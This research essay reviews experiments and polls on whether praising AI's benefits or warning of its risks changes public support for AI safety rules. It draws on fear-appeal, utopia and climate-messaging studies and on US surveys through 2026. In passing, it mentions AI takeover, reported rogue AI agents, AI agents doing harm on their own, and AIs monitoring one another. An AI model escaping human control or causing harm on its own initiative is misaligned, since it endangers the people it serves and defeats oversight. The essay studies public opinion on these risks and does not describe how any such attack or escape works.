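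A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that praise had no effect. But the researchers could detect a 0.21-point change in support for regulation after the warning, and the two groups were nearly the same size, which suggests that a fall of about 0.16 points after the praise would also have been significant. Any fall they observed was therefore probably smaller than that, or less than 3% of the scale's range.

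The experiment compares the two articles with each other more fairly than it compares either one with the control group. The researchers removed people from both article groups if they spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, but the control group had no article to read, so this rule removed no one from it. The people who remained in the article groups may therefore have been more patient or conscientious than those in the control group.

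The negative article, which covered errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, was also fairly mild for this debate. A warning about human extinction might have raised support for regulation by a larger or smaller amount.

### A single sentence in 2020

An earlier experiment shows that a very short message may do little. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Participants read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a sentence saying that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, both sentences, or neither.

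The experiment measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read only the warning, 2.55 among those who read both, and 2.50 among those who read neither. The only statistically significant difference was between the hopeful sentence alone and the warning alone, and it was small. So the experiment gives no sign that reading the hopeful sentence changed support compared with reading neither.

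Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly-looking robots, or murderous AIs from films. The pictures had no overall effect, but they mattered in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the murderous AIs with the warning. An AI company's advertisement usually combines a hopeful message with pleasant images, so testing only the words could underestimate the advertisement's effect.

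### Headlines and concern about catastrophe

The experiments that came closest to measuring concern about catastrophe were designed to test a claim by some critics of AI safety advocates that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

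Headlines about catastrophe made people think that AI was more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a 10-point scale, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The groups that read about AI's benefits could show whether doing so lowers concern about catastrophe, but Hoes and Gilardi don't state this effect in the text of their article. They plot these groups' average ratings in a figure and report numerical estimates only for the headlines about catastrophe, because their question was about distraction. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the public, also mentions that some people read about benefits but doesn't report how they reacted.

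Hoes and Gilardi have made public the data needed to answer this question. In their second experiment, with 3,000 people, they also asked participants about their feelings toward AI and their support for policies to govern it. The data could be used to check whether headlines about benefits improved people's feelings toward AI, whether those people then worried less about catastrophe, and whether they became less supportive of regulation. This would test most of the critics' argument with a sample almost twice as large as the one Efendic and colleagues used to study nuclear power and food preservatives.

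In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower after reading about catastrophe in the second experiment, but not in the third. So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of concern to divide among topics. This indirectly suggests that visions of AI's benefits are less likely to harm safety just by taking up attention. But people may find it harder to keep benefits and risks in mind together than two kinds of risk, because risks are reasons to worry about AI and benefits are a reason to welcome it.

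*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Whether talk of benefits affects these resources is also an open question. A newspaper has limited pages and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, even if readers and attendees can care about several things.

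### Studies with warnings but no praise

Other recent researchers have tested warnings about AI without testing praise. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's views before and after they read one of five packets about AI. Four packets differed in the kind of AI they described and whether they used human terms for it. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles on severe risks to society, but no packet presented the benefits as strongly.

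Experts could react differently from the public, as Critch assumed when he defended Amodei's essay as useful to AI developers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts each read one of four texts. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts offered a positive vision, so the survey can't test Critch's claim, but it shows that experts will take part in this kind of experiment.

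The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested messages about AI on a much larger scale. Between December 2022 and August 2024, 8,255 people took part in its interviews, group discussions and survey experiments (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Its main report, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This is a kind of conditional message, because it describes a good result and what people must do to get it. But the institute wants to build understanding of bias and fairness, so its advice may not apply to the risk of losing control of AI.

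### The results side by side

The next table compares the AI experiments that included both praise and warnings. Unless otherwise noted, each number is the difference from a control group that read neither.

| Message | What people rated | After praise | After a warning | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 | Same survey |
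| Paragraph on energy | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies (−100 to 100) | −4.2, not significant | +5.4 | Same survey |
| Paragraph on energy | AI's effect on humanity (−100 to 100) | +1.8, not significant | −10.5 | Same survey |
| Mock news article | Whether benefits outweigh risks (1 to 7) | +0.24 | −0.67 | Same survey |
| Mock news article | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | No significant change | +0.21 | Same survey |
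| Mock news article | Understanding all problems before release (1 to 7) | No significant change | +0.31 | Same survey |
| One sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI (0 to 4) | +0.09, not significant | −0.09, not significant | Same survey |
| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | No estimate in the article's text | +0.25 to +0.28 | Same survey |

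Praise changed what people thought of AI's benefits but had little or no detectable effect on the rules they wanted, while warnings changed both. This is evidence against the claim that hearing about benefits makes the public complacent, at least compared with hearing nothing. Both kinds of warning raised support for regulation, which is also evidence against the idea that ordinary warnings put people off it.

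Publicizing benefits looks worse for safety when it takes the place of a warning, as it might when a chief executive has time for only one speech. In the experiment on energy, people who read the negative message ended up almost 10 points more supportive of environmental regulation than people who read the positive one. More than half of this gap came from the effect of the negative message. So an executive who talks about cures instead of risks might leave safety with less support, mainly because she didn't give the warning, even if her speech made nobody less worried.

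Nobody in these experiments answered the same questions again days or weeks later, so we don't know how long any change in their views lasted. Even a small change could matter in an election if millions of people see the message, but only if it doesn't fade by the next morning. The experiments also can't show what happens when people hear the same promise repeatedly from different companies.

### Liking AI and wanting it to be safe

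Some of these results are about support for AI, but people can support both AI and safety. A parent might want an AI tutor for her child and a law that makes companies test it first. Tegmark wants governments to encourage AI tools and forbid AGI, so he would support AI on some questions and oppose it on others.

Scales that measure support for AI can hide concern about its risks. Bingaman and colleagues counted opposition to "banning artificial intelligence altogether" as support for AI. Someone who wants strict safety tests but no ban would correctly count as a supporter, but researchers couldn't tell from her answer how much risk she is willing to accept.

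The University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that most Americans supported developing AI and that, in the same survey, a majority also favored regulating it. In an experiment, mock news articles praising AI increased support for developing it without significantly reducing support for regulation.

Attitudes toward AI and regulation are somewhat related, though. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The figure was 83% among people who expected AI's effects to be very negative and 57% among those who expected an equal mix of good and bad. Even among people who expected positive effects, 43% wanted more regulation.

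The gap between 83% and 43% is much larger than any effect of praise in the experiments, possibly because years of experience shape people's views more than a single paragraph can. Optimists and pessimists may also differ in other ways that affect how much regulation they want, such as politics or trust in government. If those differences explain the gap, making pessimists more hopeful about AI won't give them the optimists' views on regulation.

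Research in Germany gives some support to the second explanation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. They found that support for legal requirements on AI was strongly linked to whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate and to which parties they preferred. Neither is a belief about what AI could do for medicine. The survey shows only which opinions go together, not what would happen if a message changed one of them.

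Even support for regulation is an imperfect measure of how much people prioritize safety, because survey respondents who want the government to regulate AI may be thinking of privacy, jobs or electricity bills. A good test of the critics' claim would measure support for rules that directly address loss of control, such as compulsory outside testing of the most capable systems.

### Short texts and long visions

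These messages are very different from an essay such as *Machines of Loving Grace*. The longest text that praised AI in these experiments had 426 words and described fairly ordinary improvements, such as better diagnoses and personalized lessons. Amodei's essay is many times longer and describes far greater benefits, which could make it more persuasive or more alarming.

Bingaman and colleagues thought a single sentence might have been too weak to change opinions, and the later experiment with full news articles did find clearer effects. But the two experiments also used different questions, and ChatGPT was released in the four years between them. Length alone may not explain the difference, so we can't assume that an essay 30 times longer would have an even larger effect.

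The readers differ as well. Most participants in these experiments belonged to online panels and read what researchers gave them, often for a small payment (75 cents in the study by Brodeur and colleagues). People who read a long essay usually choose to do so, and many already have firm opinions about AI. Many others see only a headline or a short clip, so the experiments with headlines and paragraphs are a better guide to how Amodei's promises affect the general public than to how they affect readers of his essays.

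None of the AI experiments that tested praise looked specifically at legislators, their advisers or investors, so they don't test the argument about the prize. A legislator could vote against a safety law because of the money at stake without believing that AI is safe.

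## Does hope move people to act, or let them relax?

The experiments on AI messages measured opinions, but Amodei's claim that fear motivates people and "we need hope as well" is about what people do. Psychologists have studied for decades how fear and hope affect what people do about other subjects, including smoking, vaccines, exams and climate change. They have good evidence that a warning works better when people believe the recommended action will help. They have weaker evidence that a picture of a wonderful future makes people act, and people who enjoy imagining success often try less hard to achieve it.

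### Threat and efficacy

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. For example, a leaflet might warn that tetanus can kill and say that a vaccine is the best protection. According to most theories of fear appeals, a reader who feels threatened then considers whether the vaccine works and whether she can get it. Psychologists call her beliefs about these two things *efficacy*. If she sees no way to protect herself, she may try to get rid of the fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the leaflet exaggerates.

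Some theorists expect a warning that omits efficacy to backfire, and others expect it only to work less well. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested both predictions by combining results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. In each sample, some people received a fear appeal and others received a milder message or none.

On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). The average person who received a fear appeal ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't, so fear appeals still worked without one, but about half as well.

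Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, although the effect was negative in some individual experiments. In one experiment with just 22 people in each comparison, warnings had an effect of −0.60 without an efficacy statement and 1.40 with one. In a larger experiment, with about 277 people in each comparison, the effects were −0.01 and 0.81.

In the same analysis, very frightening messages worked almost as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05). This matters for the dispute about whether Amodei should write "AI takeover" instead of "autonomy risks". If warnings about AI work the same way, blunter language would neither help much nor drive people away. But the comparison is based on only 21 samples, and the true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

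Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter criteria, accepting only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect size of 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (0.71). This fits Amodei's claim better, because fear and confidence changed behaviour only in combination. Six experiments are few, but they address the question more directly than the hundreds in which people only reported their attitudes or intentions.

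Studies rarely measure behaviour, even in vaccine research, where it is easy to observe. Of the 54 articles in the review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without it.

The two parts of efficacy may not matter equally. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had larger effects on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the recommended action would work. Telling people they could do it made no detectable difference. The second result is less certain, because only one experiment in the analysis had varied the two kinds of statement separately. If both results hold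 for AI, campaigners should spend more time explaining how outside testing would catch a dangerous system, and less time assuring people that their voices matter.

Efficacy is much narrower than the hope in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The tetanus leaflet describes a vaccine that prevents the disease, not how pleasant life will be without tetanus. Research on fear appeals therefore supports adding a remedy to a warning, but a promise that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease is not a remedy for losing control of AI.

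### Imagining a better society

In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) studied whether people work harder for a society they can picture. Across eight studies, a total of 595 people imagined life in 2050 after a particular change. Depending on the study, people had dealt with climate change, governments had legalized marijuana or relaxed abortion laws, or some religious groups had become more powerful. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's, and the researchers compared these ratings with what participants supported now.

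People were more willing to support a change if they expected it to make others warmer and more moral. This suggests that readers may care more about how people would treat one another than about how rich AI could make them. But the finding is only a correlation, and the support may come first. Someone who already wants to legalize marijuana may imagine a friendlier 2050 for that reason.

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, tested cause and effect more directly. They asked some people to imagine their ideal society, and these people then reported stronger intentions to criticize and change the society they lived in. This is some of the best evidence that positive visions move people to act. However, the participants imagined futures that suited them, while people who read about AI's benefits are shown a future designed by someone else, often the head of a company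 that hopes to build it.

The content of a utopia mattered. In *Greens or space invaders*, a later pair of experiments, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people one of two ready-made utopias. The "Green" city had clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everyone. The "Sci-Fi" city had immense energy sources, material wealth for all, and computers and robots that met almost every human need. A control group wrote about an ordinary day.

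The Sci-Fi city, which is very close to what AI companies promise, didn't motivate people. In the first experiment, with 124 people, those who liked the Green city more were also more eager to change society and more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the Sci-Fi city was not reliably linked to either. In the second experiment, with 288 people, those who read about the Green city reported stronger intentions to sign petitions, give money and take other action for the environment than either of the other groups did.

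Fernando and colleagues think this is because people could see a role for themselves in building the Green city. Participants agreed more strongly that ordinary people could help bring it about. Most people can't design a robot, and many expect technology to advance whatever they do. People who read a vision of powerful AI are in much the same position, because they are waiting for a few companies to deliver the future it describes.

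The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Sci-Fi city. Most of the actions in the second experiment were environmental, so people who had just read about wildlife had an obvious reason to favor them. The first experiment used a general measure of wanting to change society, but neither utopia beat the control group on it on average. The utopias differed only in how liking them was linked to wanting change, and people who like ecological utopias may have been keener on activism to begin with. Nobody asked readers of the Sci-Fi text whether they wanted technology to be safe. The experiments show that people can like a future of abundance without wanting to do anything about it. This is less than the critics claim, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to recruit people with such a vision.

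### Enjoying success in advance

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg, has found that how people think about a future they want matters a great deal. *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) distinguishes *expectations*, judgements that something is likely, from *fantasies*, pleasant thoughts and images of it. A graduate has a positive expectation if she thinks she will probably find a job, and a positive fantasy if she happily pictures herself in her new office, whatever she thinks of her chances.

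Researchers followed four groups of people: graduates looking for work, students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam and patients having a hip replaced. Weeks or months later, those with positive expectations had tried harder and done better, while those with more positive fantasies had tried less hard and done worse. These results don't show that the fantasies caused the difference, since a graduate who was already doing little to find work may have had more time to daydream.

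Oettingen and Reininger (2016) explain the result by saying that a fantasy lets people enjoy the future now, as if it were easy to reach. They think this reduces effort, at least when the goal is difficult. Alignment is very difficult, so if the same effect occurs with AI, a reader who has just enjoyed imagining a world without cancer may feel less need to work for it.

Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*, in which people first imagine what they want and then think about what stands in the way. A student might picture passing an exam and then think about how often she goes out instead of studying. In four experiments described in *Self-regulation of goal setting* (2001), the effect of this exercise depended on whether people expected to succeed:

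| What people thought about | Commitment if they expected to succeed | Commitment if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| The wished-for future, then the obstacle | Strong | Weak |
| Only the wished-for future | Moderate | Moderate |
| Only the present reality | Moderate | Moderate |

Mental contrasting made people take their chances of success seriously, so they committed to goals they thought they could reach and gave up on the others. The third study in *Functions of Utopia* found that contrasting also helps explain the effect of imagining an ideal society. People who pictured their utopia and then compared it with present society became more willing to get involved.

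A conditional vision names the risks in the way, so it gives readers what they need for this exercise. If the research carries over, such a vision should strengthen the commitment of readers who think alignment is solvable. Readers who think it is hopeless may give up. A vision that left out the risks might discourage them less, but it would also teach them nothing about what needs doing. Defenders of conditional visions would therefore need to name the risks and also persuade readers that they can be overcome.

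Mentioning an obstacle may not be enough to move people to act, either. Oettingen's participants thought hard about obstacles to their own wishes, while someone reading *Machines of Loving Grace* can read its warning about risks in a few seconds. The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest came closer to mental contrasting by asking about AI safety, but any contestants who didn't realize alignment was hard couldn't contrast their wish with that obstacle.

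Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, report that contrasting also works when people imagine a future they fear, as long as they compare it with the pleasant reality that keeps them from acting. A smoker might imagine lung disease and then think about how much he enjoys cigarettes. This weakens the argument that people need a positive vision in particular. Someone who pictured an AI catastrophe and then thought about how useful and profitable AI is now might become just as committed to preventing it.

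### News of progress

Climate campaigners have long argued about whether gloomy messages wear people out. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) made use of the news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. They had 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions.

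People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were therefore less motivated to help reduce emissions. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of solving the problem, which was supposed to be its advantage. In an earlier survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that motivation was strongly linked to negative emotions but only weakly to hope.

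The experiment is often relevant to AI, but it has a weakness. *Good news about good news* (Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) notes that Hornsey and Fielding asked people how the message had affected their attitudes. Someone who has just read a cheerful message can guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds.

Chiancone and colleagues, mostly undergraduates in a social science class at the University of Chicago, designed an experiment to avoid this. They gave 2,001 Americans a quiz about climate change, then told some of them the right answers to up to three questions, all of which were good news. American emissions had fallen by about 15% since 2007, solar plants cost about 80% less to build than ten years earlier, and wind and solar power employed four times as many Americans as coal. Most participants had been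 too pessimistic about each fact, and 92% had underestimated how much the cost of solar plants had fallen.

The good news had no detectable average effect on people's worry, their belief that they could help, their support for higher taxes and stronger climate policy, or how much of a possible $100 prize they chose to give to a climate group. The most pessimistic people gave about $3.42 less for each piece of good news, but this could easily have been chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

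These results count against both the hope that good news will motivate people and the fear that it will make them complacent. But the news didn't make people more optimistic that the world would cut its emissions enough. If people didn't become more hopeful, the experiment can't show how greater hope would have affected their actions. It also included many more Democrats than Republicans, so the results apply mostly to people who already cared about the climate.

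Other experiments have given mixed results. Chiancone and colleagues describe one that compared a hopeful climate video with a "doom and gloom" one and found no difference in how risky people thought climate change was or how likely they were to change their behaviour. Reynolds (2020), in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*, reports on a study suggesting that people engage more with climate appeals that have a pessimistic ending than with those that have an optimistic one. Small changes in design seem to be enough to change the result, as one would expect if the real effect is small.

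### One message, several outcomes

A message can also raise one kind of support while lowering another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action, all proposed by experts, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they let participants complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task and paid for a real tree for each page finished.

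The methods that did best on the first three outcomes all seemed to reduce the number of trees:

| Method | Where it did best | Effect there | Tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making climate change feel closer | Belief in climate change | +2.3% | Fell |
| Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | Support for climate policies | +2.6% | Fell |
| Arousing negative emotions | Willingness to share information | +12.1% | Fell |

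So frightening or upsetting people was the best way to get them to share a post, which takes seconds, but it made them do less of the work that took time. If warnings about AI have similar effects, a post seen by 100 million people may lead them to do very little beyond sharing it.

The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so they may have reduced it because people had limited time to spare for a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each method took, some of the reductions remained, but five other methods now appeared to increase tree planting, including telling people about the scientific consensus and about changing social norms. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a suggestion for the next experiment than as a finding.

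The effects also depended on what people already believed. Among those who were doubtful or only moderately convinced about climate change, arousing negative emotions seemed to reduce support for climate policies. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's worry that alarming messages provoke a backlash, and it goes against the average result for fear appeals. However, the researchers had to estimate people's prior beliefs because they hadn't asked everyone about them.

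None of the 11 methods used a vision of a wonderful future. A message about effective collective action came closest to hope, and it raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. It gave people a reason to think that acting together works, much as an efficacy statement does in a fear appeal.

### The promise of a technical fix

Critics of positive visions worry most about promises that technology will take care of the danger. People have had the same worry about *geoengineering*, the deliberate altering of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If voters think engineers can cool the planet later, they may see less reason to pay for cutting emissions now. Economists call it *moral hazard* when protection from a danger makes people less careful about it.

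Hope can lead people to relax even when they reason well. Suppose there is a 40% chance of severe climate damage, and cutting emissions would lower it to 20%, a reduction of 20 percentage points. Now suppose engineers promise a cooling technology that would also halve the risk. The technology alone would lower the risk to 20%, and adding the emissions cuts would lower it to 10%, so the cuts now remove only 10 points. A voter who thought the cuts were barely worth their cost should now oppose them. If the cuts are dropped and the technology later fails, the risk will still be 40%.

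The news could also have the opposite effect. People who learn that serious scientists are considering dimming the sun may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought. Which reaction is stronger depends on whether they focus more on the remedy or on the fact that anyone thinks it necessary.

Chiancone and colleagues' quiz is only a weak test of moral hazard. Telling people that solar plants had become 80% cheaper didn't reduce their support for climate policy. But solar power cuts emissions, so a lower price makes the policy easier to carry out, whereas geoengineering could make the policy seem unnecessary.

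People make both kinds of promise about AI. A better method for testing AI systems is like a cheaper solar panel because it makes a safety law cheaper to obey and easier to enforce. Huang's prediction that millions of cheap AIs will monitor one another is more like geoengineering. Someone who believes it may see little need for outside testing, and without that testing there could be no other protection if the monitors failed. The likely effect on safety therefore depends on whether a promised fix would help people carry out safety policies or replace those policies.

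### What people are hopeful about

Many of these results make more sense when different kinds of hope are separated. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, combined 46 sets of results on hope and climate action. Overall, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18. But people who were hopeful about taking action themselves were much more engaged (0.40), while those whose hope came from thinking climate change wasn't a problem were less engaged by the same amount (−0.40). Attempts to make people more hopeful increased their engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations, which would put the average person ahead of about 53% of the comparison group.

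Joining a campaign may also make people more hopeful about it, which could explain part of the correlations. Even so, a survey that asks only how hopeful people are about AI would group together people we would expect to behave very differently.

A simple model that Chiancone and colleagues use for climate action shows why. Suppose a person values a successful outcome at *B*, helping costs her *c*, and her help raises the chance of success by *δ*. If she cares only about the result, she should help when *δB* > *c*. For example, if she values a safe future with AI at $100,000 and writing to her senator takes $5 worth of her time, she should write if her letter raises the chance of that future by more than 1 in 20,000.

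Hope that a goal is worth reaching raises *B*, the value of reaching it, which justifies more effort, just as a larger prize justifies a bigger safety budget. But an essay about cures won't move a reader to write a letter she thinks will do nothing, because however much she values the cures, she multiplies that value by a zero chance of making a difference. This may be why people could like the Sci-Fi city without wanting to do anything.

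Hope that effort will work raises *δ*. The research on fear appeals, the message about collective action and the correlation of 0.40 all point to this kind of hope. *Hope as an enabler of climate change adaptation* (Mortreux, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes, on theoretical grounds, that hope can lead people to adapt when they can identify both a goal and a way to reach it.

Reassurance that things are going well can raise or lower *δ*. Someone who had despaired may start to help because she now thinks success is possible, while someone already helping may stop because she thinks others will succeed without her. If a message has both effects on different people, the average effect could be close to zero, although Chiancone and colleagues looked for differences in how people responded and found no convincing ones.

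People also act for reasons the model leaves out. One letter rarely decides whether a law passes, yet people write letters because they think it is right or because their friends do. A vision that makes people feel part of a movement could lead them to act for similar reasons, even if it doesn't change what they expect to happen.

### From health and climate to AI

Most research on fear appeals is about health, where people can usually protect themselves. Warnings work less well when people can't. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, the effect was 0.55 standard deviations for messages about cancer and only 0.06 for those about the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, though with a wide margin of error. The risk of losing control of AI is more like an environmental problem, because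 people can't protect themselves from it individually.

Most citizens have no obvious way to protect themselves from AI on their own. They can vote, contact a politician, give money or join a campaign, but none of these makes them safer if others do nothing. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) rather than a repeated one (0.21), so campaigners may do better with a single request, such as calling a senator about a particular bill, than with a general call to get involved.

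Efficacy statements about AI are also harder to make honestly. Doctors know that the tetanus vaccine works, but nobody knows whether today's methods will keep a superintelligent AI under control. A campaigner can truthfully say that compulsory testing would catch some dangerous systems. Claiming that it would solve the problem may get her more signatures, but it would also give people a false reason to relax once the law passes.

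The biggest difference is that hopeful messages about the climate usually describe progress against the danger, such as falling emissions, while most visions of AI describe the benefits of the dangerous technology itself. A closer comparison would be an advertisement about what people can do with oil, which none of these climate studies tested. Climate research is therefore a better guide to how people would react to news that alignment is going well than to a promise that AI will cure cancer.

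Opinions about AI may also be easier to shift than opinions about climate change. Americans had been arguing about climate change for decades when Chiancone and colleagues quizzed them, and most people in the 63-country study already believed in it strongly. Many people have thought much less about AI, so the same kind of message could have a larger effect, in either direction.

The research on personal goals may apply best to the few people who can work on AI safety directly. An engineer deciding whether to move into alignment research has a difficult goal, a real choice and some idea of her chances, much like Oettingen's graduates looking for jobs. Researchers could give one group of engineering students an essay about a good future with AI, give a second group the same essay plus an exercise on the obstacles, and have a third group read only about the obstacles. Six months later, they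 could count how many in each group had applied for safety jobs. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the essay had added anything.

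## What happened to public opinion and policy

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2021 and 2026. Toward the end of that period, AI companies and investors paid for large campaigns to promote its benefits, while the federal government talked less about AI's dangers and more about winning a race to build it.

If critics of positive visions are right, promises about AI's benefits should have calmed the public or made officials and investors more eager to develop AI quickly. If Amodei is right about a backlash, the warnings of 2023 and 2024 should have polarized the issue and reduced political support for safety. Defenders of positive visions expect hope to draw people into safety work and bring rivals together. Opinion polls measure neither effect, so the events of these years are the weakest test of their view.

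### Growing concern in the United States

The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Roser notes that in 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one (52% against 9%), and 37% said both equally. Pew's wording was slightly different in 2021, when it defined AI first and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs". That may have sounded more ordinary and could explain a little of the change.

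Most of the rise in concern had happened by August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Pew found that month that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* 14 months later, and Leading the Future began in August 2025. Their messages reached a public that was already worried, and it stayed about as worried. There is also no sign in Pew's figures that alarming talk in 2023 and 2024 made people less concerned about AI.

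Two polls from late September 2026 included questions closer to the priority given to safety. They were Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC survey.

| Question | Answer | Source |
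|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| What should American AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop building powerful systems until experts can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
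| How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
| How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | Labow |

People can agree that something "could potentially" threaten human survival even if they think it unlikely, so the 73% who were concerned may include many such people. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone who mainly fears terrorists could want independent safety standards without having thought about alignment.

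Quinnipiac's September poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have made respondents more worried about survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as the 55% in March. People's expectations for their own lives seem to depend less on such news.

Many Americans also expect some benefits from AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which people were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but more pessimistic than optimistic overall. They wanted to slow AI down, not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called promoting innovation highly important. Conditional visions aim for this mixture of hope and caution, but these polls don't show whether any vision produced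 it.

Leading the Future's own survey had much more positive results. It found that 52% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters online. This result is probably the exception, because all five surveys that Roser compared chose their participants at random and found more negative views than positive ones. The same Axios article cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

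### Have the parties divided?

The evidence for Amodei's claim about polarization is mixed. In Pew's 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a small gap. AP-NORC found a larger one, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. Yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The parties differed more on protecting the environment and competing with other countries.

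The gap also seems recent. Pew titled its September 2026 report *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*. The timing fits the change of president in 2025 better than the sensational warnings of 2023, since people often take their view of an issue from their party's leaders. If the warnings had divided the parties, the gap should have appeared sooner.

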